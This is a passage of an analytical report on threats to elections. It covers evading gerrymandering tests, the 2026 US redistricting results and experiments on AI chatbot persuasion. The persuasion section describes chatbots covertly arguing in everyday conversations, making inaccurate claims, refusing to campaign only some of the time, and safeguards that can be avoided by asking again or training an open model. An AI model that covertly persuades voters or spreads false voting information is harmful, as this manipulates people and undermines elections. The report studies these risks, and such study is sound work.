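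A more serious problem is that in a state with few seats and evenly spread voters, such as Iowa, even neutral maps normally produce a large efficiency gap. If turnout is equal across districts, the gap is (S − ½) − 2(V − ½), where S is a party's share of the seats and V its share of the vote. Republicans won all four of Iowa's seats in 2024 with 56.5 per cent of the vote, so the gap was 37 per cent, more than four times the suggested limit. Any map on which they won all four seats would have had the same gap, and 69 per cent of Wang and Merrill's neutral maps gave them all four on that year's presidential votes.

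Symmetry measures compare how many seats each party would win with the same share of the vote. They can misidentify which party a plan favours. In Utah, where about 70 per cent of voters favoured Republicans, DeFord and colleagues found that popular symmetry scores marked every plan with a Democratic seat as a strong Republican gerrymander. Only plans that gave Republicans all four seats received a good score.

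### Optimising for seats and passing the test

When a limit on a score is published, mapmakers can design their maps to stay within it. Ratliff and colleagues repeated their search for extreme maps but accepted only those with an efficiency gap within 8 per cent. Republicans could still win 30 of the 36 Texas seats, down from 34 without the limit. When the search instead limited the difference between a party's median and mean district vote, they could still win 34. For both houses of Pennsylvania's legislature, the search found maps that gave Democrats the most seats it could reach while keeping four different scores within bounds.

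Tidy districts are also weak evidence that a map is fair. After a court struck down North Carolina's oddly shaped congressional map in the last decade, the state adopted one with much tidier districts and a similar partisan effect. *The (homological) persistence of gerrymandering* (2020) biased a ReCom walk towards one party and then towards the other. The average results of the two runs differed by three to four seats, but a mathematical summary of the maps' geography barely changed.

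Ensemble tests are harder to evade because they measure seats, which are what a party wants. They limit how much a party can gain but don't force it to draw a neutral map. Around 2016, both people and software could easily draw North Carolina plans with anywhere from 7 to 10 Republican seats out of 13. If a court rejects only the most extreme few per cent of maps, a party can build its own ensemble in private and choose the most favourable map that would pass.

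Some versions of the test also miss biased maps. Clark and colleagues studied one that starts from the suspect map, makes a series of many small random changes to it, and checks whether almost all the maps along the way are less extreme. They built deliberately biased maps of North Carolina and recorded how often the test flagged them.

| Measure the map exploits, and the test checks | Share of biased maps flagged |
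|---|---|
| Partisan Gini (asymmetry across all vote shares) | 98% |
| Efficiency gap | 76% |
| Mean–median difference | 62% |
| Number of safe seats | 10% |
| Partisan bias (extra seats at an even vote) | 0.5% |

The test almost never flagged a neutral map. It did badly when the measure was safe seats or partisan bias, probably because these measures can take only a few values, so a biased map ties with many of its neighbours. A party that wants safe seats could exploit this weakness if analysts checked only that measure. Each biased map was checked only on the measure it was built to exploit, so analysts who check several measures would probably catch more biased maps.

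The sampler itself can get stuck. Gold constructed a three-district map on a square grid that ReCom almost never leaves. Merging any two neighbouring districts produces two large areas joined by a long corridor two units wide, with a third area attached to the middle of the corridor by a thin strip. A cut that divides the population evenly has to run along the corridor, and very few random spanning trees allow such a cut. If each half of the corridor is m units long, the chance that a tree allows one is at most 2 × (8/9)^(m/2) for even m. That bound is about half of one per cent for m = 100 and less than one in eight billion for m = 400.

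This shows that ReCom does not always reach a representative sample in reasonable time, but it gives a party little practical help in hiding a gerrymander. The districts are long tendrils wrapped around each other, which would attract attention. Analysts can also start from other maps. McWhorter and DeFord used eleven starting points in New Hampshire and checked that the results agreed. Such agreement is strong evidence, but not proof, that the sample is representative, and nobody has yet proved how long ReCom needs on real maps.

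A party's lawyers are more likely to attack the choice of baseline. *Complexity and Geometry of Sampling Connected Graph Partitions* (2019) notes that it is easy to invent a sampling method that makes any given plan look like an outlier. It is unclear whether anyone could do this with a baseline that rival experts would accept.

Where officials in hybrid regimes have falsified past vote counts, an ensemble's estimates of who would win each district will be wrong, because they rely on those counts. American studies can mostly ignore this problem. *Implications of Distance over Redistricting Maps* (2022) partly avoids it by measuring how far a map lies from the most typical lawful map, without using election results. It finds that known gerrymanders lie unusually far away, though distance alone cannot show which party benefits.

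### What language models add

In *Agentmandering* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), two language models negotiate a district map, one playing the Republicans and the other the Democrats. The ReCom algorithm draws 100 candidate maps, one model chooses a map, and the other makes one of its districts final. They then swap roles and repeat this for the remaining territory. Mathematicians had already designed this procedure, which resembles the rule that one child cuts the cake and the other picks a slice.

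The language models contribute little. ReCom still draws all the district lines, and when Li and colleagues replaced the models with simple rules, such as taking the map with the largest partisan gain, the results were about as stable from run to run, though somewhat worse on the paper's measure of unfairness. Nine different language models also scored nearly the same. The results therefore seem to depend mostly on the negotiating procedure.

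The evidence that the maps are fairer is also weak. The paper measures partisan bias as the average Democratic vote across districts, which hardly depends on where the boundaries run. It measures unfairness as the share of residents whose preferred party lost in their district, which packing lowers. In the ten-district example, 39 per cent of voters are on the losing side under the greedy map and 34 per cent under the cautious one, so the cautious map would count as fairer even though it entrenches the government more. A party that can draw the map alone also has no reason to negotiate.

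### How much of this is AI

Software that searches for the best map counts as AI in the broad sense that includes optimisation, but it does not learn from data and has little in common with what most people now call AI. Integer programs for districting are over fifty years old, and ReCom and short bursts are random walks with simple rules. The recent advances come mainly from better algorithms, detailed public data and faster computers.

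Documented partisan use is also less advanced than what research shows is possible. Republicans used sophisticated mapping software in their campaign to redraw swing states after the 2010 census, and Democrats organised a response in 2016. The experiments in Texas and North Carolina show that a party could automate the search for a favourable map, but they do not show that any government has adopted a map produced that way.

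Machine learning might help most with forecasting. A mapmaker who could predict more accurately how each neighbourhood will vote could spread supporters more thinly without losing seats to local surprises. Better local data would protect much less against a national swing, which cuts the greedy map's seats from seven to none.

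## Election returns: how the redrawn US districts performed in 2026

Ten American states adopted new congressional maps between August 2025 and June 2026, mostly to gain seats for one party, and nine of them used those maps on 3 November 2026. President Trump had started the redistricting to protect a narrow Republican majority in the House of Representatives, but Republicans lost the House in a landslide.

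The United States is a useful test because its vote counts are public and reliable, so analysts can apply the 2026 votes to the 2024 districts. Political scientists disagree about how democratic the country still is. Levitsky and Way argued in 2025 that it was sliding toward competitive authoritarianism, while critics replied that the courts, the states and a well-funded opposition still constrained the president. The Republican defeat does not settle the argument, because incumbents can lose in a competitive authoritarian regime.

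### From Texas to Louisiana v. Callais

States normally redraw their districts once a decade, after the census. Republicans won the House by only 220 seats to 215 in 2024, and in the summer of 2025 Trump urged Republican states to redraw early. Texas went first, with a map meant to add five Republican seats. A lower court found that the legislature had probably sorted voters by race, but the Supreme Court let the state use the map, as KIOS's *After Texas ruling, Trump and Republicans head to 2026* reported in December 2025.

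California's Democrats responded with Proposition 50, a constitutional amendment that replaced an independent commission's districts with the Democratic-led legislature's map, which targeted five Republican seats. On 4 November 2025, 64 per cent of voters approved the amendment. Republicans in Missouri and North Carolina had meanwhile redrawn their maps to target one Democratic seat each. Ohio, whose constitution required a new map, adopted one that targeted two Democratic seats. In Utah, a judge threw out the Republican map and imposed one with a Democratic-leaning district in Salt Lake City.

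The Supreme Court set off a second round of redistricting on 29 April 2026 with its ruling in *Louisiana v. Callais*. States had long drawn some districts with Black or Hispanic majorities to comply with Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act. The court ruled that complying with Section 2 did not justify Louisiana's use of race in drawing its map, which made it easier for states to break up those districts. Louisiana's governor suspended a primary after officials had mailed some ballots, and the legislature eliminated a majority-Black district. Tennessee split a majority-Black district in Memphis, Alabama returned to a map that courts had blocked, and Florida, which had prepared for the ruling, targeted four Democratic seats.

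Several other attempts failed. State senators in Indiana and South Carolina rejected maps that Trump wanted. Virginia's voters approved a map that could have given Democrats four more seats, but the state's supreme court struck it down.

### What the maps yielded

News organisations count the redrawn seats differently. In June, WTOP News (2026) counted 16 seats that Republicans hoped to gain and six that Democrats hoped to gain. After the election, The Pulse of NH's *Who won the redistricting war?* listed 15 Republican targets because it left out Missouri. Opponents there had collected enough signatures to force a referendum, the courts kept the old districts in place, and voters rejected the new map on election day. The table uses WTOP's counts, which include Missouri.

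| State | Seats the map was meant to gain | Target seats won | Republican seats in the state, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 5 Republican | 1 | 25, then 24 of 38 |
| Florida | 4 Republican | At most 1 | 20, then 20 of 28 |
| Ohio | 2 Republican | 0 | 10, then 7 of 15 |
| North Carolina | 1 Republican | 0 | 10, then 3 of 14 |
| Tennessee | 1 Republican | 1 | 8 of 9 before; gained the 9th district, lost the 4th |
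| Alabama | 1 Republican | 0 | 5, then 5 of 7 |
| Louisiana | 1 Republican | Runoff on 12 December | 4, then 3 to 5 of 6 |
| Missouri | 1 Republican | Map not in use | 6, then 5 of 8 |
| California | 5 Democratic | 5 | 9, then 4 of 52 |
| Utah | 1 Democratic | 1 | 4, then 3 of 4 |

Republicans won two of the 15 seats they had targeted under the maps in use, and Democrats held at least 11. Of the other two, Florida's 9th district was still too close to project the day after the vote, and Louisiana's 6th, which the legislature redrew after *Callais*, goes to a December runoff that Republicans are favourites to win. Louisiana's 5th district, which Republicans already hold, also has a runoff that day. The runoffs cannot change control of the House, where Democrats had 259 of the 435 seats by 24 November, according to the Associated Press's *Democrat Victoria Broderick wins Tennessee House seat,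 ousting Rep. Scott DesJarlais* (2026).

### Why the target districts failed

Democrats won 56 per cent of the national House vote and Republicans 42 per cent, the widest gap in 50 years, as NPR's *The midterms were the largest win for either party in 50 years* (2026) reported. Voters were unhappy with Trump, the economy and the war with Iran. The margins in the Republican maps were too thin to withstand a swing of that size.

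Before the vote, the political scientist Jonathan Rodden had identified a weakness in the new maps of six Republican states. He concluded in *Did Mid-Decade Redistricting Make Congressional Districts Less Competitive?* that the mapmakers had relied on the 2024 presidential results and tried to make each seat at least 55 per cent Republican. Only five districts in the six states looked competitive on those results, meaning that each party had between 45 and 55 per cent of the vote. On the average of all statewide elections from 2016 to 2024, 15 did. In Texas, the redraw appeared to cut the number of competitive seats from two to none on the 2024 results, but to raise it from two to four on the longer average.

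Trende (2026), in *Did Re-Redistricting Actually Hurt Republicans?*, compared each North Carolina district's House result with its presidential result two years earlier and found a median swing of about 17.4 points toward the Democrats. A Republican facing that swing would have needed a district where Trump had won nearly 59 per cent of the two-party vote, since a 55 per cent share is a lead of only ten points. Trump would have carried North Carolina's redrawn 1st district by almost 12 points, but its Democratic incumbent held on. In Alabama's 2nd, where Trump's lead would have been larger, the Democrat won by more than seven points. Republicans did win their target district in Memphis, but by just over one point, where Trump would have won by 21.

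Latino voters account for much of the failure in Texas. Trump carried 13 of the 16 counties along the state's southern border in 2024, and the mapmakers assumed that Republicans would keep those voters. Joshua Blank of the Texas Politics Project told CBS News (*Challenges may lie ahead for Republicans after redistricting in Texas backfires*) that the districts depended on Hispanic voters splitting about evenly or leaning Republican, and could not work if 60, 65 or 70 per cent of them voted Democratic. In a district where Latinos cast 60 per cent of the votes, a shift among them from an even split to 65–35 for the Democrats lowers the Republican's share of the total vote by nine points, even if nobody else changes sides.

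The national shift among Hispanic voters was smaller. Boston 25 News' *Trump-backed Republican redistricting sought a midterm edge. It didn't work* cites a voter poll in which about a third of Hispanics backed the Republican House candidate, compared with roughly four in ten who had voted for Trump. But the losses in South Texas were too large to blame on small errors in the map. Democrats won the 28th district by more than 62,000 votes and the 34th by more than 32,000. They also took the 15th from its Republican incumbent by nearly 50,000. The redraw had left that district's share of Trump voters unchanged, but three in five of its adults were new to the incumbent.

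Two other Republican incumbents have a stronger case that redistricting caused their defeats. To weaken the Democrat in North Carolina's 1st district, the legislature moved Republican voters into it from the neighbouring 3rd and moved Democratic-leaning areas into the 3rd. Republicans failed to win the 1st and lost the 3rd by 258 votes, according to Legal 500's *Recounts, Concessions, And A Different Delegation* (2026). In Tennessee, breaking up the Memphis seat made the 4th district less Republican. Its incumbent, who had won 70 per cent of the vote in 2024, lost by fewer than 400 votes out of about 196,000.

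### Whether the old maps would have been worse

The day after the election, CBS News' *Did Republican efforts to redistrict the House turn into a dummymander?* called the Texas map a dummymander, a gerrymander that backfires on the party that drew it, because Republicans had ended up with fewer seats than before. But comparing the result with 2024 mixes the effect of the map with the effect of the swing in votes. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, and other Republicans replied that the party would have done worse in the old districts, and most of the available estimates support them.

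Trende tested the reply by applying each state's 2026 swing to earlier districts. He found that in Texas, under the earlier lines, Democrats would have held all five target seats and probably taken the two Republican seats they flipped. The new map therefore saved Republicans one seat, the 32nd. In Florida, the new lines may have saved two Republican incumbents. In Tennessee, they made no net difference, with one seat gained and one lost. In North Carolina, an earlier map would have given Democrats ten of the 14 seats, one fewer than they won.

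The same method suggests that Democrats would have won most of the five seats they targeted with Proposition 50 even without it. They won all five, and California Republicans fell from nine seats to four, but Trende estimates that the swing alone would have left Republicans with five, or perhaps four, on the commission's map. In Utah, the court's map may even have helped Republicans. It packed Salt Lake City's Democrats into one district, which their candidate won by 47 points. The old map divided the city's voters among four districts, and three Republicans could have lost on it.

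These estimates are rough because Trende wrote before the count was complete and assumed that the same swing would have reached every district. Some incumbents had to introduce themselves to new voters, and different districts might have attracted different challengers. But two other analyses agree with the general result. Rakich (2026), in *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?*, found that Republicans won several more seats than they would have under the 2024 maps. A New York Times analysis, quoted in Political Wire's *Redistricting Wars Didn’t Really Backfire on Republicans* (2026), found that redistricting backfired only in North Carolina, and only barely.

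The effect of Ohio's map is disputed. Hunt (2026), in *Republican gerrymandering worked pretty well in Texas and Florida*, counts Ohio as a second state where the map may have cost Republicans seats. He also points to maps that were rejected in Indiana and South Carolina. The Cook Political Report, which rates American elections, found that those maps might have given Democrats as many as eight of Indiana's nine seats and six of South Carolina's seven. The Republican state senators who rejected Trump's maps probably saved their party several seats in Congress.

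### How much harder the maps made it to remove the majority

In June, Axios' *How Republicans made the House harder for Democrats to win* (2026) estimated that, to win the House, Democrats needed to beat Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential margin by 4.9 points under the new maps, up from 3.1 under the old ones. Harris lost the national vote by 1.5 points, so the national lead Democrats needed rose from about 1.6 points to about 3.4. The new maps would have decided control of the House if the Democratic lead had fallen between those figures, but Democrats led by 14 points.

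The Downballot's *Trump's redistricting wars are not over yet* gives a similar estimate based on the median district, the middle one of the 435 when ranked by Trump's margin. Trump won the median district by 3.1 points on the 2024 maps and by 4.5 on the new ones. By both measures, the whole redistricting campaign gained less than two points, far too little to stop a swing that also flipped safe seats. In Hungary, a governing party whose map had been in place longer suffered a similar reversal the same year.

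The maps could still help Republicans in 2028 and 2030. Rakich, quoted in RedState's *The 'Dummymanders Hurt Republicans' Narrative Takes Another Hit* (2026), took five points off the Democratic margin in every House race. Democrats would still have won the national vote by nine points, but Republicans would have won ten of North Carolina's 14 seats instead of three. Coriale, Kolliner and Kaplan (2025), in *Political Control Over Redistricting and the Partisan Balance in Congress*, found that in earlier decades, Republicans' share of a state's House seats was 8.2 percentage points higher over the three elections after they took sole control of its redistricting than it would otherwise have been.

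Wisconsin shows that a gerrymandered map can preserve a Republican majority in a strong Democratic year. Democrats won the state's lower house by 53 seats to 46 in 2026, using districts that the governor and legislature had agreed on after a court rejected the old ones. The Election Law Clinic at Harvard and Law Forward, a Wisconsin legal group, applied the 2026 votes to the old Republican map. Truthout's *Wisconsin’s Former GOP Maps Would Have Blocked Democratic “Blue Wave”* reports that Republicans would have kept control by 61 seats to 38. Both groups want to ban partisan gerrymandering, but their result fits Mattingly's earlier finding about how few votes Republicans needed for a majority on such a map. Wisconsin was also a milder test than the national election, since the Democratic candidate for governor won by eight points.

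A party also has to keep the power to draw the map. According to The Downballot, Democratic victories in 2026 ended Republicans' ability to pass new maps the following year in seven states, including Texas and North Carolina. Democrats could try to redraw districts in up to a dozen states before 2028, though they face more legal obstacles, one of which Maryland's voters have already removed. In a federal country, an incumbent who redraws districts in friendly states gives the opposition a reason to do the same in the states it controls.

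### The data and software behind the maps

Rodden's analysis is the best evidence of how Republicans drew the districts. It infers the data they relied on and their 55 per cent target from the finished maps, but it does not identify the software they used. A mapmaker could produce such districts by adjusting boundaries on a screen or by running an automated search, and the finished map would not show which. The 2026 results are therefore evidence about engineered maps, but not evidence that anyone used AI to draw them.

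Rodden's averages also show that mapmakers could have seen the danger without AI, because published results from earlier elections were enough to identify three times as many competitive seats. Some Republicans did see it, and their warnings helped to stop the redraw in Indiana, Kansas, Nebraska and South Carolina. Elsewhere, Republican mapmakers had little room to reduce the risk, because they were trying to win more seats from maps that already favoured the party while moving as few of their incumbents' voters as possible.

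An optimiser could search for the map that keeps a majority across many possible swings in the vote, instead of the one that wins the most seats on last year's votes. That would probably have meant targeting fewer seats in 2026. The optimiser would also need a reasonable guess about who will vote. Justin Levitt, a law professor who tracks redistricting, expects this to be especially hard to predict in 2028, the first presidential election in a dozen years without Trump on the ballot.

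## Experiments: AI persuasion, targeting and discouraging voters

The Republicans' new districts failed in 2026 because too many voters changed sides. Redrawing districts can't prevent that, but persuasion might, and researchers have run large experiments on how far chatbots can change political opinions. These chatbots use large language models, AI systems that learn to write from vast amounts of text. In a typical experiment, participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discuss it with a chatbot by text, and rate their agreement again. The researchers randomly assign some people to a chatbot that tries to persuade them and others to a control group. The chatbot's effect is the difference between the two groups' ratings.

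### Moving opinions on policies and candidates

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, which tested 19 language models on 707 British political issues. The researchers collected 76,977 responses from more than 42,000 people. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and a typical one moved opinion by about nine points. A conversation with GPT-4o, a model from the American company OpenAI, was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

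Lin and colleagues (*Nature*, December 2025) ran experiments before three national elections to test whether chatbots could also change people's views of candidates. Each participant exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported one of the leading candidates. More than 2,300 people took part in the United States, about two months before the 2024 election. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and one supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections, the effect on opposition voters was about ten points. The American effect may have been smaller because most voters already had firm opinions of Trump.

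Some participants also changed the vote they said they would cast. David Rand, a senior author on the study, estimated that roughly one in ten did so in Canada and Poland and one in 25 in the United States, in Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). He added that intentions are not votes. Even so, these effects are large for politics. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) notes that a realistic estimate for political advertising is a shift of less than one percentage point in vote choice. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots directly with campaign advertisements, in two experiments with 19,145 people and seven leading models, and found the chatbots more persuasive. Anthropic's Claude models had the largest effect and xAI's Grok the smallest.

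### Chatbots against expert persuaders

Campaigns already employ people to persuade voters, so a chatbot changes little unless it is cheaper or better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with five groups of human persuaders, without telling participants whether they were talking to a person or a model. The human persuaders included debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. There were also canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

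| Human persuaders | Number | Opinion shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but it did not make them significantly more persuasive. The AI lost its lead only when the researchers made it write as briefly and as slowly as the debaters. It normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. This suggests that the AI's advantage comes mostly from writing more, and that it might be smaller in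 speech, because hearing 294 words takes longer than reading them.

The researchers also tested whether the AI could get people to give money. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation about something else, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

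The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues varied the models, their training and their instructions, so readers can compare the size of each effect.

| Change | Added persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply with a model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.3 |
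| The same method with commercial models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Personalising the arguments | 0.4 |

Training matters at least as much as size. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size, but OpenAI had trained them differently after their initial training on text. Hackenburg and colleagues also used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how much a given reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. With this method, a small open model that can run on a laptop became as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A government or party would therefore not need the largest models, but it would need a large set of conversations in which changes of opinion had been measured.

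The most persuasive instruction was to give people facts. Moral appeals and the patient listening that canvassers use did worse than a bare request to be persuasive. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim went with about 0.3 points more persuasion. This is a correlation, but *Just the Facts* (2026) tested the role of facts directly by having chatbots argue against conspiracy theories. The effect fell sharply when the chatbot could not use evidence or reasoned counterarguments. Halving the length of the conversation, with about a third fewer claims, made no detectable difference. Evidence therefore seems essential, but beyond some point more of it may add little, at least on conspiracy theories.

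An AI's claims can persuade people without being true. Checks in the 2025 study rated 81 per cent of all claims as accurate, but only 62 per cent of those from the newer GPT-4o when it was told to use facts. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by an estimated 16 points, or 26 among people who disagreed at the start, and about 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate. Telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. But in the 2026 comparison with experts, participants were hardly more likely to suspect a persuader of making things up when more of the claims were wrong.

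Researchers still disagree about personal targeting. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, write that most scholars accept that it works, but that it depends on the disputed assumption that different groups respond differently to the same message. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of using people's existing opinions, reasons and personal details, and none added more than one point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. One likely reason is that people state their objections during a conversation, so a chatbot can respond to those objections without knowing anything about the person beforehand.

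### Covert and open persuasion

A chatbot could also slip political arguments into everyday conversations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 people over eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

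Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. On the study's main scale, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, a smaller gap but still about tenfold. This is probably partly because the covert chatbot could argue only when the subject came up, while the open one could argue throughout. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot make its users sit through an open attempt to persuade them.

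People can evidently change their minds even when they know a chatbot is trying to persuade them. Participants in the election experiments knew this, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out. It is less clear how much a warning helps. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive on British policy issues. One version of the notice showed participants the chatbot's exact instructions. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short general warning before the conversation also gave some protection. But in *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect on conspiracy beliefs. That estimate was imprecise enough to allow for a moderate reduction, so the three results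 may not conflict.

### Attention, opposing messages and fading

Participants in these experiments are paid to read what the chatbot writes. In a real campaign, most people would have to choose to talk politics with a machine for ten minutes or more, and some may resent being asked. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and Britain to judge different kinds of campaign contact. They report that people judged contact more harshly when it tried to persuade, and also when it used AI.

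The effects also fade. In the 2025 British study, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained after a month, and in the American election experiment about a third did. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants in their comparison with experts five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The AI's effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months.

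Invented but plausible numbers can illustrate how much these limits matter. Suppose a party gets 5 per cent of the electorate, all of them opposition supporters, to talk to its chatbot a month before an election. One in ten switches sides, as in Canada and Poland, and a third of those who switch still support the party on polling day. The party gains 0.17 per cent of the vote, which adds a third of a percentage point to its lead. That could decide a very close race but would not have changed the result of the American landslide of 2026.

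Finding people to talk to is also expensive. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, compared costs using two survey experiments and a simulation of a real campaign. They estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary methods, according to Simon (2026) in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. At those rates, a party that wanted to persuade 100,000 voters would pay $4.8 million to $7.5 million with a chatbot instead of $10 million.

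Experiments measure a chatbot's effect when no opponent responds, but in a competitive election the other party can use a chatbot too. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI were as powerful in practice as in experiments, its effects should be visible by now, since every campaign and intelligence agency can use it. He finds no evidence of them. This is a good argument against very large effects but a weaker one against small ones, because a half-point shift would be hard to detect in election returns and rival campaigns could cancel each other out. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly use AI for two-way text conversations with voters, but the effect on votes is unknown.

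### Discouraging people from voting

An incumbent can also gain by keeping opposition supporters from voting. A supporter who switches sides adds two votes to the government's lead, and one who abstains adds one. Abstention may be easier to achieve because it does not require them to like the government.

None of these experiments tried to lower turnout, so the case that AI could do so is still a projection. Ethics may be part of the reason, since a realistic test would give voters false information or frighten them before a real election. The nearest evidence concerns other political acts. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, in which chatbots raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. It found no correlation between a chatbot's effect on attitudes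 and its effect on behaviour, and supplying information, which changes opinions, did not clearly lead people to act. How well a chatbot changes opinions is therefore a poor guide to whether it could change turnout. Signing a petition also takes only a moment during the study, while a voter who has been talked out of voting has until polling day to reconsider.

There is some indirect evidence that AI could discourage people from voting. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers told a chatbot either to strengthen or to weaken people's views on subjects such as housing and immigration. The conversations made people less confident in their opinions for up to 21 days, but there was no sign that they could make anyone more confident. If people who are less sure of their views are also less likely to vote, which the study did not test, a government could benefit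 from making its opponents doubt their views, even without converting them.

Participants' failure to notice inaccurate claims suggests that many people would also believe false voting information from a chatbot, such as a wrong polling date. But a date is much easier to check than an argument about tax policy, and opposition parties have a strong incentive to publicise the correct one. False information would do most harm if it reached people shortly before the vote through a source they normally trust, such as a government service.

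Threats depend even less on AI. A warning that a voter will lose a job or benefit is frightening if the sender can carry it out, whether a person or an AI wrote it. AI could make such messages cheaper to write and easier to fit to each person's circumstances, but the fear would still come from the government's control of jobs, benefits and police. A government can also make sure someone cannot vote by removing their name from the voter roll, without persuading or frightening anyone.

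### What an incumbent can do that other campaigns cannot

Several of the limits on AI persuasion are weaker for a government. In the experiments, nobody argues against the chatbot, and a government that dominates television and restricts its opponents' access to voters can bring a country closer to those conditions. It may still lose, as Hungary's Fidesz did in 2026 after using AI in its campaign.

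Much of the cost of persuasion comes from reaching people, which a government may also be able to do more cheaply than a party. Citizens can ignore a party's chatbot, but they might have to use a government one to renew a document or claim a benefit. They still wouldn't have to discuss politics with it. If the chatbot raised politics openly, it would look like propaganda, and *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) suggests that this would make it less persuasive. In that experiment, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics over three rounds of messages, and it was less persuasive when participants believed it was politically biased.

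A government would gain little from using state records only to personalise arguments, which added 0.4 points in the 2025 British study. The records are more useful for deciding whom to contact. Chatbots had a larger effect on people who initially disagreed with them, and in the election experiments they were better at winning over opponents than at strengthening existing support. Tax, benefit and school records could help a government find wavering opponents and their telephone numbers. Mistakes in such a list would do a campaign little harm, as the earlier arithmetic about classifiers showed.

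A government could have the most far-reaching effect by influencing the chatbots people already use. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that when every campaign has access to the same AI, power may pass to the companies that supply it, which can decide what positions their models will argue for. A government that owned or could pressure a supplier would share that power. Governments might also influence models through their training data. In the election experiments, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Rand told AFP that the models were probably reproducing patterns in their training data, where right-leaning material tends to be less accurate. If so, a government whose media dominated publishing in a language might tilt models' answers in that language without any company's cooperation.

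Such a tilt would have to be covert to avoid suspicion, and covert persuasion had little effect in the eight-week experiment. If half the electorate used a tilted chatbot and it had the same one-point effect, about half a per cent of voters would change their minds on one policy, and fewer would change their vote. The experiment does not rule out larger effects from several years of use, or from a chatbot that leaves out news of a scandal instead of arguing about a policy.

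Commercial models refuse to campaign only some of the time. For *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, researchers asked a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to argue for a flat tax even if it meant higher taxes for people on lower incomes. It refused in five of ten trial runs, offering to compare tax systems instead. A user who was refused could ask again. A government could also avoid the company's safeguards by training an open model on its own computers, as the experiment with the laptop-sized model showed.

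## Surveys and field studies: vote buying, workplace pressure and the secret ballot

A party can pay or frighten people into voting its way without changing their minds. Political scientists call this clientelism, which means giving or withholding benefits, such as food, cash, jobs or welfare payments, in return for political support. Ballot secrecy should make such deals pointless. If nobody else can learn how people voted, even when the voters want to prove it, they can take the gift and vote as they like.

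### Why parties pay people they cannot check

Stokes (2005) explains in *Perverse Accountability* how parties get around this problem. Voters normally hold politicians to account for their actions in office, but accountability becomes perverse when parties punish voters for how they vote.

In her model, the same party and voter meet at every election. The party offers a gift worth b to the voter, who would rather vote for the opposition. Let d be the smallest payment that would make up for this dislike if the vote were public. A voter who takes the gift and votes for the opposition anyway gets caught with probability p, and then never receives another gift. A number β between 0 and 1 measures how much the voter values the next gift compared with this one. The voter keeps the bargain if:

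d ≤ λb, where λ = pβ / (1 − β + pβ)

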